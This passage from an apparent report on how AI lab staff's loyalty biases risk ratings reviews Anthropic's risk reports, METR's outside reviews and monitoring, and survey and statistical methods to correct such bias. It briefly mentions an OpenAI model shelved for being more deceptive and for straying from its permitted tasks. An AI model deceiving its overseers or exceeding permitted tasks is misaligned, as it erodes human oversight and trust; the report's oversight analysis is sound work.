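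The February rating was wrong because of a fact its writers apparently didn't know. Loyalty may have made them less likely to check, but a neutral outsider who trusted the company's list of safeguards would have made the same mistake. Adjusting staff opinions for optimism wouldn't have uncovered it either, because someone had to check whether the filters were running.

On misalignment, Anthropic argued that a model was "very unlikely" to have severe, hidden and widespread bad aims. The August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) gives four arguments for this: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, how the company trained its current models, and tests of those models. Anthropic concluded from each argument that such aims were "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

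Whether four such arguments add up to "very unlikely" depends on how separate they are. Suppose "unlikely" means 15% and "somewhat unlikely" means 30%, with two arguments of each kind. For someone who starts at even odds, four independent arguments would give odds of

(0.15 / 0.85)² × (0.30 / 0.70)² ≈ 0.006

or a chance of about 0.6%. If all four depended on the same assumption, such as that a model can't hide its aims during testing, the chance would stay near 15%.

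Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's opinion in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of the company's safeguards and training. They judged the risk report far from good enough to rule out misalignment with confidence, and weren't sure Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples missing from the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

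Their reason for agreeing matters because it will stop applying as models become more capable. Good training may also make a more capable model safe if it is trained in the same way, but when a model is safe because it can't do much damage, each new model needs a new argument. Jurkovic and colleagues also describe their review as relatively lightweight, since it drew only on Anthropic's internal risk report.

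### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR had much more access for its November review of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It again agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold by then.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains how Anthropic's policy defines dramatic acceleration. The company must see or expect progress at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI must plausibly be the cause. A 2.1-fold speedup would meet this definition and a 1.9-fold speedup would not, although the two are almost the same in practice.

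According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic described its speedup from AI differently in public and in private. In the public version, the company acknowledged a significant speedup, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version that METR read, its central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

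If the best estimate is 1.97 and errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3, the chance that the true speedup exceeds 2 is 46%. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which would lower that chance somewhat, perhaps to a third. Either way, "not yet" sounds more certain than the estimate justifies.

Anthropic may have had commercial reasons to keep the estimate private, but it could have told the public that it might already have passed a factor of 2 without revealing anything useful to a competitor. Cotra reports that in early November the company told investors in a filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Companies can face lawsuits for leaving important risks out of such filings, so Anthropic had a stronger reason to disclose the risk there. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed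 the threshold.

### Other companies

Most of this section is about Anthropic because it has published the most for outsiders to criticise. Outsiders can't show that a company has overstated its safety ratings if the company never explains them.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers more of the industry. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in this pilot, in which METR assessed the danger from misaligned AI agents working inside the companies. METR made its own assessment instead of reviewing an argument written by a company. That removes one source of bias, because whoever writes the first draft decides which dangers to discuss and what counts as evidence. METR also said that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

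Other outside reviewers grade companies mainly on their policies and what they publish. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C− in the July 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index. No company got higher than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

A C+ on the index is compatible with a "low" risk rating, because the index grades how responsibly a company behaves, while a risk report estimates how likely its present models are to cause a disaster. A careless company with a weak model could get a bad grade and still be harmless. The companies also don't grade themselves on the index's scale, so subtracting the outside grade from a self-rating wouldn't measure affiliation optimism. The institute has its own position too, having organised the 2023 open letter that called for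 a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Its ranking of the companies is probably more reliable than its letter grades, because a general tendency to grade harshly would lower all the grades but needn't change their order.

Companies sometimes assess their own models unfavorably and act on the result. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to the tasks it was permitted to do.

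A self-assessment that goes against the company's interests generally deserves more weight, because bias toward approval makes approvals less informative but leaves rejections quite convincing. Suppose biased staff approve 95% of safe models and 60% of unsafe ones. An approval is then only about 1.6 times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one, while a rejection is eight times as likely for an unsafe model as for a safe one.

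OpenAI's decision shows that its tests could stop a release at least once. The public can't see the cases where staff had doubts and released the model anyway, so we can't infer from this decision how many unsafe models would get through. OpenAI also released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the delay may have hurt the company less than abandoning a whole generation would have.

### How independent is METR?

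*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic, because an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it.

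The essay responded to Amodei's September promise to give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison is weak in one important way, because a bank can't remove its supervisors when it dislikes their findings.

Anthropic began the arrangement in October. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) that six METR staff had received nearly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessment team, along with company hardware and workspace. Anthropic has no veto over what they publish about risk. The six are few compared with the 1,334 Anthropic employees who answered the August survey.

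Working inside the company should give METR better information, but it could also make its staff think more like employees. In the mock trials described earlier, law students came to favour their assigned side within 40 minutes. METR's staff are assigned to find faults, which might instead bias them against the company. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

METR also relied on Anthropic for most of its evidence when it evaluated the model Mythos 5.1 in September (METR, 2026). This evidence included scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR ran a small number of its own tests over ten working days. If Anthropic's staff answer a questionnaire too optimistically, METR may repeat their error, and its agreement would then look like independent confirmation.

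Anthropic can also limit what METR examines. Brinsa writes that the company could decline individual requests for information during the longer assessment that ended in October. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the result would have embarrassed the company.

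Anthropic could veto the whole text of the May and October reviews, though it redacted nothing in either. For the November reviews it could redact only non-public information, but it made the heavy redactions described earlier. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the missing details had commercial value and might help rivals speed up.

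That defence is reasonable, because publishing details of how to speed up AI research could make everyone less safe. But a company can give the same reason for withholding evidence that is merely unflattering, and readers can't tell which kind of material was removed. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should obtain the full text, which would let people with no stake in Anthropic check the redactions without giving the details to its competitors.

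In May, METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in a review that the company could have vetoed. This is the best reply to the claim that METR can't criticise Anthropic. The veto might have kept even harsher reviews from appearing, but METR was always free to tell people that it was reviewing the risk report, so they would have noticed if no review had appeared. METR might still have softened its criticism to protect its access, which is much harder to detect than a veto.

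However, METR has no power to act on its criticism. Since April 2026, Anthropic has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, request an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz criticised the trust for not having used this power on the August report.

Another objection applies even to a perfectly independent reviewer. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies don't yet make standard claims about safety that anyone could clearly verify or falsify, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. METR often has to compare one group's judgement with another's, whereas an accountant can check a company's cash against its bank statements. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish the evidence itself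 so that many people can argue about it.

### Right conclusions, wrong confidence

In its May, October and November reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion that the risk was low or very low. Anthropic's bigger fault was sounding too sure. It turned five yes answers into none, and it told the public "not yet" about a threshold it privately thought it might have passed. The weapons filters are the clearest exception, because Anthropic had to change the actual rating.

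METR's agreement doesn't prove that the ratings were right, since it depended partly on Anthropic's evidence. The lack of a catastrophe also proves little, as the space shuttle program showed. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the 1986 Challenger accident, wrote in an appendix to its report that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures, and management gave the lowest. At management's rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one.

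The engineers and managers would have agreed that any particular flight would probably come back. The 24 flights before the accident did come back, which hardly helped to show who was right. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row is

engineers: 0.99^24 ≈ 0.79

managers: 0.99999^24 ≈ 0.9998

so the safe flights favoured the managers by less than 1.3 to 1. The loss of the 25th then favoured the engineers by 1,000 to 1. Over the whole programme NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

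Both groups were connected to the same space programme, so affiliation alone can't explain a thousandfold difference. The engineers worked with parts that cracked and leaked, and the managers had to defend a launch schedule. An average of everyone at NASA would have hidden the disagreement. An AI company's single rating can also hide disagreement unless the company reports how far the staff who test the models disagree with the executives who release them.

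Engineers and managers can all expect a safe flight and still have risk estimates that justify very different safeguards. If a disaster would cost $1 trillion, it is worth spending up to $10 million to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of it, and up to $10 billion to remove a 1 in 100 risk.

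## How to ask staff so that less bias enters

If a survey had asked NASA's staff only whether the next shuttle flight would probably fail, engineers and managers would both have said no, and their disagreement about the risk would have stayed hidden. Poor wording can also lead staff towards the answer their employer wants.

Much of the procedure below comes from recommendations METR made in 2026, after reviewing Anthropic's 16-person survey and running its own survey of 349 technical workers. Nobody has tested the whole procedure on AI lab staff.

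| Step | Part of the affiliation gap it reduces | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the quantity exactly | Differences in how people understood the question | METR's survey of technical workers |
| 2. Take probabilities as numbers, including very low ones | Differences in how people understood the question | Recommended by METR, untested |
| 3. Use a neutral title and neutral wording | Reporting effect | Recommended by METR, untested |
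| 4. Let an outside body collect anonymous answers | Reporting effect | In use, but nobody has measured the effect |
| 5. Ask managers and productivity researchers too | None directly, but it may reduce errors people make about their own work | Recommended by METR, untested |
| 6. Record tenure, role and equity | None, but it helps to separate the causes | Indirect |
| 7. Ask for weaknesses and similar past cases before the estimate | Selection and socialization effects, where they are error | Experiments with mixed results |
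| 8. Follow up on all answers or none | Reporting effect | Untested |
| 9. Score forecasts against outcomes | Reporting effect, and perhaps sincere bias over time | Mixed |
| 10. Have staff of every lab rate every lab | None, but it measures favouritism | Untested proposal |

### Ask for one exact quantity, as a number

METR's respondents said AI made them three times as fast but at most twice as valuable, so a survey has to specify whether it is asking about speed or value. METR tried three ways of asking about value: how many months respondents would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of themselves without AI the team would need to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI.

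Someone who answers "two months" to the first question should answer "half" to the third. METR designed these questions to match, but the answers differed noticeably. It also expected the question about copies to produce larger numbers, because a bigger team spends more time coordinating, but the numbers weren't clearly larger. Even a carefully defined question can mislead, so it is safer to ask for the same quantity in two ways and publish both results.

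METR removed 10 of its original 359 respondents because their answers had too many problems, such as one answer implying that AI helped and another implying that it hurt. This check catches careless respondents, but it misses biased ones whose answers are consistent, such as someone who doubles every estimate.

People may think harder when their answers have consequences. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, but nobody had to pay. METR suggests actually taking away some people's access and asking how much their employer would accept as compensation. A lab could ask each manager how much extra budget would make up for a month without AI, then draw a price at random. If the price was above the manager's figure, the team would get that amount and lose the tools for the month. A manager who exaggerated AI's value could miss a payment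 worth more than the tools, so managers would do best to answer honestly. No lab seems to have tried this.

METR recommends either adding an option such as "very unlikely (<1% chance)" to probability questions or letting people enter any percentage. Free entry is probably better for rare dangers, because "below 1%" covers both 1 in 200 and 1 in 100,000. But people may type "1%" to mean "very small". A lab could check this by asking half its staff for a percentage and the other half for "1 in how many". If the first group's median was 1% and the second's was 1 in 2,000, the format would have changed the median twentyfold.

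### One question rewritten

Anthropic's survey about Claude Opus 4.6 shows how many hints can surround a single question. The rewrite below follows METR's advice but is untested.

| Part | Original | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Title | METR gives it as "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" (ASL-4 is the next safety level) | Survey on what Claude Opus 4.6 can do |
| Label above the question | Described abilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months | The work of an entry-level researcher |
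| Question | Could the model replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding? | Suppose Anthropic spends three months improving the model's tools and scaffolding without retraining it. What is the chance that it could then do every task the company gives an entry-level remote researcher in a typical quarter, as well as the median such researcher and with no more supervision? |
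| Lowest answer | "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)" | 0%, with fractions such as 0.2% allowed |

METR saw nothing inappropriate in telling staff the survey's purpose. A lab could explain the purpose in a neutral sentence and add that it will publish the results whatever they are.

The rewritten question sets a strict standard, since a model that failed at one task in fifty wouldn't meet it. Staff could truthfully answer 0.2% about a model that was already speeding up research a great deal. The survey therefore needs a second question about how much the model would speed up the company's research.

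METR also recommends reporting what access each respondent had to the model, and for how long. It particularly doubts that people can judge how much better tools would improve a model they have barely used. A survey could ask how many hours each respondent has spent with the model and on what kinds of work.

To test the new wording, a lab could randomly assign half its staff to each version and compare the share in each half who put the chance at 50% or more. The difference would show how much the original wording had affected the answers.

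### Who should collect the answers, and who should give them

Employees may answer more freely if their employer never sees individual answers. AIWI, an organisation that supports AI insiders who want to raise concerns, has offered an anonymous survey to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It controls access to the survey to check that respondents work at a lab. It also promises not to compare or rank the companies, so nobody can help their employer by flattering it. But a survey about raising concerns may attract people who have concerns, which would make the labs look worse than their staff overall think they are.

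Anonymity can reduce the reporting effect but not sincere bias. A lab could measure the reporting effect among its own staff by randomly assigning them to either a named survey run by the company or an anonymous one run by outsiders. If the average estimate of some danger was 4% in the first and 9% in the second, the reporting effect would be about 5 points.

METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers how much value AI adds, rather than asking individual staff about themselves. Managers can compare several people's output and have to decide whether the tools are worth their cost. METR counts this among its highest-confidence recommendations, though it hasn't shown that managers are more accurate. Managers may also own more equity and have more to lose if a project looks bad. At NASA, managers gave the lowest estimates of danger, so on safety questions a lab should ask managers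 as well as engineers and report the two groups' answers separately.

The survey should also record when each person joined, what they do, whether they worked on what they are judging, and roughly what share of their wealth is in the company's equity. Asking recruits the same questions before their first day, a year later and after they leave would help separate selection from socialization. In METR's survey in early 2026, the median respondent expected AI to make their work 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027. METR wants to survey the same people again, partly to compare their forecasts with what they later report.

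These details can reveal who a respondent is. Four bands of tenure, five roles and three bands of equity make 60 possible combinations. If 1,334 people answer, each combination has about 22 people on average, but if 130 answer, it has about two. Anyone at the lab could then identify the safety researcher who joined in the first year and owns a lot of shares. The outside body should therefore keep the individual records and publish results only for groups of, say, ten or more. METR's pilot assessment of four AI companies suggests that several labs will cooperate with the same outside organisation.

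If some answers are unclear, the outside body should send the same follow-up question to everyone, including those whose answers were reassuring. If that would take too long, it can question a random sample of the people who gave each kind of answer. It should set the rule for follow-ups before seeing any results, and publish the answers from before and after the follow-up. It can send the question through an anonymous link, which should put less pressure on employees than a conversation with the company.

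### Listing weaknesses helps sometimes

Neutral wording doesn't correct the bias of people who sincerely overrate their employer. Psychologists have tried to reduce this kind of bias by having people consider the opposite of what they believe. Babcock and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people became less overconfident about their answers to general knowledge questions after listing reasons those answers might be wrong.

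A 1997 experiment tested this with the motorcycle lawsuit. Business students read the file, and half then had to list the weaknesses in their own side's case. The exercise narrowed the average gap between the two sides' predictions of the judge's award from $21,783 to $4,676, and raised the share of pairs that settled from 65% to 96%. Only 23 pairs did the exercise, so the remaining gap is uncertain, with a 95% range from below zero to about $17,000.

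Other instructions had failed. In the researchers' earlier work, telling people about the bias didn't change their predictions or how often they settled. Having them write an essay about the other side's point of view didn't work either, according to Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie*.

Hints in the instructions may explain part of the 1997 exercise's success. Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, reprint the full instructions, which told students that plaintiffs typically gave answers $20,000 higher than defendants did. They cut a sentence they thought too suggestive and repeated the exercise with 468 law students. Without the exercise, students representing the plaintiff predicted an award $8,172 higher than those representing the defendant, and with it they predicted one $3,065 lower. That change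 is about 1.8 standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

The students also said what they thought would be a fair settlement. The exercise barely narrowed the gap between the two sides' answers, which was $16,351 without it and $15,684 with it. If AI lab staff are similar, listing weaknesses might improve their answers to "Will outside testers get past this filter within a week?" but not to "Is this filter good enough?"

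Giving reasons why they might fail didn't improve lawyers' forecasts about real cases. Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, asked 481 American lawyers to set a minimum goal for a case headed for trial and to estimate their chance of achieving it. Of these, 212 first had to give reasons why they might fail. Average confidence was 64.3% both for them and for the other lawyers, but only 57% of all the lawyers achieved their goal. Lawyers with more than ten years' experience were no better calibrated than the rest.

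Eighteen of the 212 lawyers gave no reasons. Among the first reasons the others gave, only about 3% concerned the skill or preparation of the lawyers on either side. AI lab staff might likewise blame a possible failure on clever attackers or a tight schedule and overlook their own test design. A survey could ask specifically for the weakest part of the respondent's own work, though this is untested too.

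*Can you trust your lawyer's call?* (Jeklic, 2023) had more success with other methods. It studied 166 people acting as legal advisers, and those on the claimant's side expected awards 69% higher than those on the defendant's side. Warning them about the bias, asking them to take the other side's perspective, and asking them to make a second estimate assuming their first was wrong reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it. Since the studies disagree even about simple warnings, a lab that uses any such exercise should give it to a random half of its staff and publish both halves' answers.

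### Start from similar past cases

People who list weaknesses are still thinking mainly about the case in front of them. They could instead begin with how similar cases turned out. In 1994 the psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross reported that students who expected to finish their theses in about 34 days took more than 55. In another of their experiments, students made realistic predictions when they worked out how their experience with past assignments applied to the current one, but not when they only recalled that experience.

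Suppose a team at a lab gives its new monitoring system an 80% chance of being ready by March, and 8 of the lab's last 20 safety projects were ready on time. The team should start from 40% and explain what makes this project different from the 12 that were late. Someone outside the team should choose the past projects before hearing its estimate, because a team that wants a high number can find reasons to leave out the late ones.

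This method suits deadlines better than forecasts of what AI will be able to do. Before September 2026, AI had never solved a Millennium Prize Problem, so anyone who relied on that record would have put its chance of solving one close to zero.

### Scored forecasts and internal markets

If staff make forecasts that someone later scores, they have a reason to say what they believe. Under the Brier score, an employee who believes an event has probability *p* but reports *r* should expect a penalty of

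(*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The second part doesn't depend on the report, so the employee does best by reporting *p*. But the penalty for a small lie is small. Someone who thinks a safety test has a 30% chance of failing and reports 10% raises their expected penalty from 0.21 to 0.25. If the lab pays $100 for a perfect forecast and deducts $1 for each 0.01 of penalty, the lie costs $4 on average, and many people would pay that to avoid annoying their manager. The forecasts should therefore be anonymous to the employer as well.

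Paying for accuracy also does little to reduce sincere bias. The truck drivers described earlier stayed about as optimistic when offered up to $50 a week for accurate predictions. Stark and Milyavsky describe an experiment by Engel and Glöckner in which even €100 for an accurate prediction didn't reduce the bias of people playing a prosecutor or a defence lawyer. A record of scores is still useful because it gives staff feedback and shows outsiders whose forecasts have been accurate.

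Someone else has to keep that record. When Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues asked the lawyers afterwards, 66% said they had achieved their minimum goal, but only 57% had. The questions also need answers within months. No one can score a forecast of human extinction, but staff can forecast whether outside testers will defeat a safeguard or whether a reviewer will find a serious fault in the next risk report.

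Internal prediction markets can also reveal bad news. A market at Siemens predicted that a software project would miss its deadline, even though the usual planning tools suggested it could finish on time. *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, 2021) lists more than 25 large organisations that have used such markets, but reports that most gave them up after a short time.

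Yagudin and colleagues are more certain that companies abandon prediction markets than about why. Markets take work to maintain, and it is hard to write questions that are precise enough to settle, useful to managers and interesting to traders. Few employees are used to thinking in probabilities. A market can embarrass people by removing their excuses, and nobody may notice if it makes decisions 20% better. Some markets depended on a few enthusiasts, as Google's first one did. Hewlett-Packard's seems to have ended when the company's collaboration with academics ended.

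They advised the company that commissioned their report against starting an internal market, except perhaps for limited purposes. They also cite a review of experiments which found that markets combine public information much better than private information, and private information is the main reason to ask lab staff. Scored forecasts look more practical for an AI lab. Forecasters don't need anyone to trade with, so the method still works if only a dozen people know enough about a safety test to have an opinion.

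### Let staff of every lab rate every lab

None of these steps shows how much staff favour their own employer. To measure that, an outside body could ask staff of several labs to rate every lab, including their own, on the same scale. No one appears to have done this, so what follows is an untested proposal. Each rating would be a sum:

rating = rater's general leniency + rated lab's quality + own-lab bonus + noise

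The own-lab bonus is the extra amount people give their own employer. The two-company test at the start of this report had to assume that both groups of staff favoured their employer equally. With three labs, each can have its own bonus. Here are invented average ratings of safety work out of 10, with no noise:

| Raters | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff of A | 7.0 | 5.0 | 7.0 |
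| Staff of B | 7.0 | 6.5 | 8.0 |
| Staff of C | 5.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 |

To find A's bonus, start with how A's and C's staff rate lab B, where neither group works. A's staff give it 5 and C's staff give it 4, so A's staff are 1 point more lenient. C's staff give lab A a 5, so A's staff should give it 6 if they don't favour their employer. They give it 7, and their bonus is

7 − (5 + 5 − 4) = 1

The same method gives bonuses of 0.5 for B and 2 for C.

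Simply comparing each lab's self-rating with the average rating it gets from the other two groups would make B's staff look the most biased and C's the least, when the reverse is true. B's staff rate their own lab 2 points above that average, while C's staff rate theirs only 0.5 above. The comparison doesn't account for how generously B's staff rate every lab, or how harshly C's staff rate every lab except their own.

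One can also find A's bonus by comparing A's staff with B's, using their ratings of lab C. Both methods give 1 point in this example. If the two methods gave very different answers on real data, the difference might be due to chance, or the model might be wrong, for instance because one lab's staff had marked down a particular rival.

Real ratings would be noisy. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points after allowing for leniency, and 50 people from each lab respond, each bonus would have a margin of error of about 0.7 points. That is small enough to detect the bonuses at A and C but not the one at B. With 16 people from each lab, the margin would be about 1.2 points, and only C's bonus would be detectable.

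Staff who expect a public ranking have an incentive to inflate their own lab's score and lower its rivals' scores. The outside body could remove most of that incentive by promising, as AIWI does, not to rank the labs. It could publish the average bonus across all the labs and tell each lab only its own.

Even a precisely measured bonus isn't necessarily bias. C's staff may give their lab 2 extra points because they have seen good safety work that C hasn't published. Similarly, B's staff may know of unpublished failures, which could lower their ratings and hide some of their loyalty. Staff may also disagree about what good safety work is, and each may have joined the lab that shares their view. Like the two-company test, the method can't detect optimism that the whole industry shares.

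To estimate how much of the bonus comes from inside information, the outside body could write a confidential summary of each lab's unpublished safety work, including its failures, and show all the summaries to a random half of the raters from every lab. If C's bonus was 2 points among raters who hadn't read the summaries and 0.5 among those who had, inside information would probably account for most of the bonus. But the labs would have to let their rivals' staff read about their failures, so they might agree only to summaries of work on older models.

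## How to adjust and weight staff estimates

Even a well-designed survey leaves some bias in staff's answers, so anyone who relies on those answers has to decide how much to adjust them. One can first correct for past errors, then count how many independent opinions the answers amount to, work out how much a reassurance or a warning should change one's mind, and combine the staff's estimates with other people's. Most of the numbers below are invented because nobody seems to have published the records needed to calculate real ones.

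### Correct for past errors, but only partly

People usually get a speedup wrong by some factor, so it is convenient to measure their errors on a log scale:

error = ln(estimate / true value)

If someone claims a threefold speedup but timed work shows a twofold one, their error is ln(3/2), or 0.41. An accurate estimate has an error of zero, and an underestimate has a negative error.

Suppose a lab has checked five of its staff's earlier estimates and found errors of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.4. The errors have a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of about 0.5. The mean implies that the staff typically overestimated by a factor of 1.35, but five errors this scattered give only a rough estimate of their real bias. The analyst should therefore use shrinkage, which pulls an estimate towards a prior value, and pulls it further when there are fewer data.

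Say that before seeing these errors the analyst expected no bias on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Then

correction = average error × prior variance / (prior variance + error variance / number of errors)

= 0.30 × 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.25 / 5) ≈ 0.13

The analyst should divide the next estimate by e^0.13, or about 1.14, which reduces a claimed fourfold speedup to 3.5. Removing the whole average error would reduce it to 3.0. If the lab had fifty errors with the same average and spread, the correction would rise from 0.13 to 0.27.

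The uncertainty that remains after the correction matters more than the correction itself. Individual estimates still vary widely around the average, so the 95% range for the true speedup is about 1.3 to 9.7. The corrected figure of 3.5 is a slight improvement, but reporting it without that range misleads readers about how uncertain it is.

The result also depends on the prior. With a prior standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 0.2, the correction would be 0.25. Ideally, the prior would come from the average errors of similar groups, such as the staff of other labs. If those groups typically overestimated by 0.15, the prior should be centered on 0.15 instead of zero, and the correction would be 0.22.

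For probabilities, the same method works on log-odds, which are ln(p / (1 − p)). If staff have underestimated the risk of an accident by 0.5 on this scale, an estimate of 20% becomes 29%, and an estimate of 2% becomes 3.3%.

This method fails when the new question differs from the old ones. Google's employees were far too optimistic about their own deadlines but not clearly too optimistic about demand for its products. A correction learned from the deadlines would have made their demand forecasts less accurate.

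The correction should also cover all of the staff's error, not just the part due to affiliation optimism. Even if outsiders overestimate their speedup nearly as much as lab staff do, estimating the true speedup requires removing the staff's entire overestimate.

### Corrections borrowed from other people

Without data on past errors by the lab's own staff, any correction has to be borrowed from other people and may not fit. For example, the programmers in METR's first trial overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5, and dividing a claimed fourfold speedup by that gives 2.7. Those programmers used early-2025 tools on open-source projects, so their error may be a poor guide to that of lab researchers today. METR (2026) knows of no other study that has compared survey answers with experimental results for the same people and the same measure.

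The trial can't show what form the correction should take. Its programmers' error could also be expressed as 39 percentage points of a task's usual time. A claimed fourfold speedup means a task takes 25% of its usual time. Adding 39 points makes that 64%, which is a speedup of only 1.6. This method would cap every corrected speedup at 2.6, however large the claim, which seems absurd. But the factor of 1.5 isn't much safer for a fourfold claim, because the trial's programmers claimed speedups of only about 1.25.

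A borrowed correction does less harm when it is used as a prior. METR's factor is 0.40 on the log scale. An analyst could use that as the prior mean, with a wide standard deviation such as 0.4, and then update it with the lab's five errors. The resulting correction would be 0.32, determined mostly by the lab's own record.

### Optimism uplifts in official use

The British government routinely corrects project estimates using data from past projects of the same kind. HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* tells officials to adjust a project's estimated costs, benefits and duration explicitly. Officials without good data of their own can use standard percentages, which the guidance takes from a 2002 study of overruns by the consultancy Mott MacDonald.

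HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance examples of appraisal calculations* works through an unusual civil engineering project with an estimated cost of £100 million. The upper-bound uplift for such projects is 66%, so officials start by allowing £166 million. Later they find a specific risk that would add £30 million, and spend £10 million to prevent it. The estimate rises to £110 million, but the uplift falls from £66 million to £36 million, for a total of £146 million. Keeping the full uplift would have meant setting money aside for a risk they had already paid to prevent.

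Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of large projects, developed a more detailed method called reference class forecasting. The forecaster collects similar past projects, works out how far each one overran, and uses that distribution to set an uplift, the percentage to add to the new estimate. The uplift depends on how much risk the sponsor will accept. In 2004 guidance for the Department for Transport, Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI recommended adding 40% to the estimated cost of a rail project if the sponsor would accept a 50% chance of an overrun, and 57% if the sponsor would accept only a 20% chance. The department's appraisal guidance, *TAG*, still offers a workbook of uplift curves.

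An AI lab could do the same with its deadlines. If half of its past safety projects took no more than 1.4 times as long as planned, a team that plans on 10 weeks should expect 14. If 80% took no more than twice as long, an executive who wants to be 80% sure of the deadline should allow 20 weeks.

However, published uplifts give people a reason to pad their figures. An employee who expects readers to divide every claim by 1.5 can write "six" when they mean "four".

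### Sixteen colleagues may be worth two opinions

Colleagues read the same documents and talk to each other, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of every two people have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of opinions among *n* people is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This is how many independent people it would take to produce an equally reliable average. For 16 colleagues with a correlation of 0.5, as many people as answered Anthropic's survey about Claude Opus 4.6, it is

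16 / (1 + 15 × 0.5) ≈ 1.9

Asking more colleagues hardly helps, because the effective number of independent opinions can never exceed 1/ρ. With a correlation (ρ) of 0.5, even the 1,334 employees who answered Anthropic's August survey would count as only about two independent opinions. Four outsiders from separate organisations, with a correlation of 0.1, would count as 3.1.

The correlation, ρ, has to be estimated from people's errors on many scored forecasts, not from their answers, since people who are all correct also agree. If the error that all staff share and each person's individual error both have a standard deviation of 0.4, the shared error accounts for half of the total variance, so ρ is 0.5. A lab without such records should try several values of ρ. Sixteen people are equivalent to 6.4 independent opinions if ρ is 0.1, and to 1.1 if it is 0.9.

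The same formula applies to the five past errors in the first calculation. If all five came from the same month and concerned the same overpraised model, their correlation might be 0.5, and they would count as only 1.7 independent errors. The correction would then shrink from 0.13 to 0.06.

The formula is unreliable when some pairs of people are much more alike than others, for example when half the respondents are on one team. It also covers only errors that vary from question to question. If everyone in the industry always overestimates by 30%, asking more people won't remove that error, however independent they are.

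### What a reassurance is worth

Staff often give a verdict, such as "this model is safe", instead of a number. How much the verdict should change a reader's mind depends on how often staff would give the same verdict if it were false.

Take the biased staff from the discussion of OpenAI's shelved model, who approve 95% of safe models and 60% of unsafe ones, and a reader who thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is unsafe. If they say "safe", the chance that the model is unsafe becomes

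(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 0.066

or 6.6%. If they say "unsafe", it becomes

(0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 0.47

or 47%. The reassurance lowers the risk by less than 4 points, while the warning raises it by 37.

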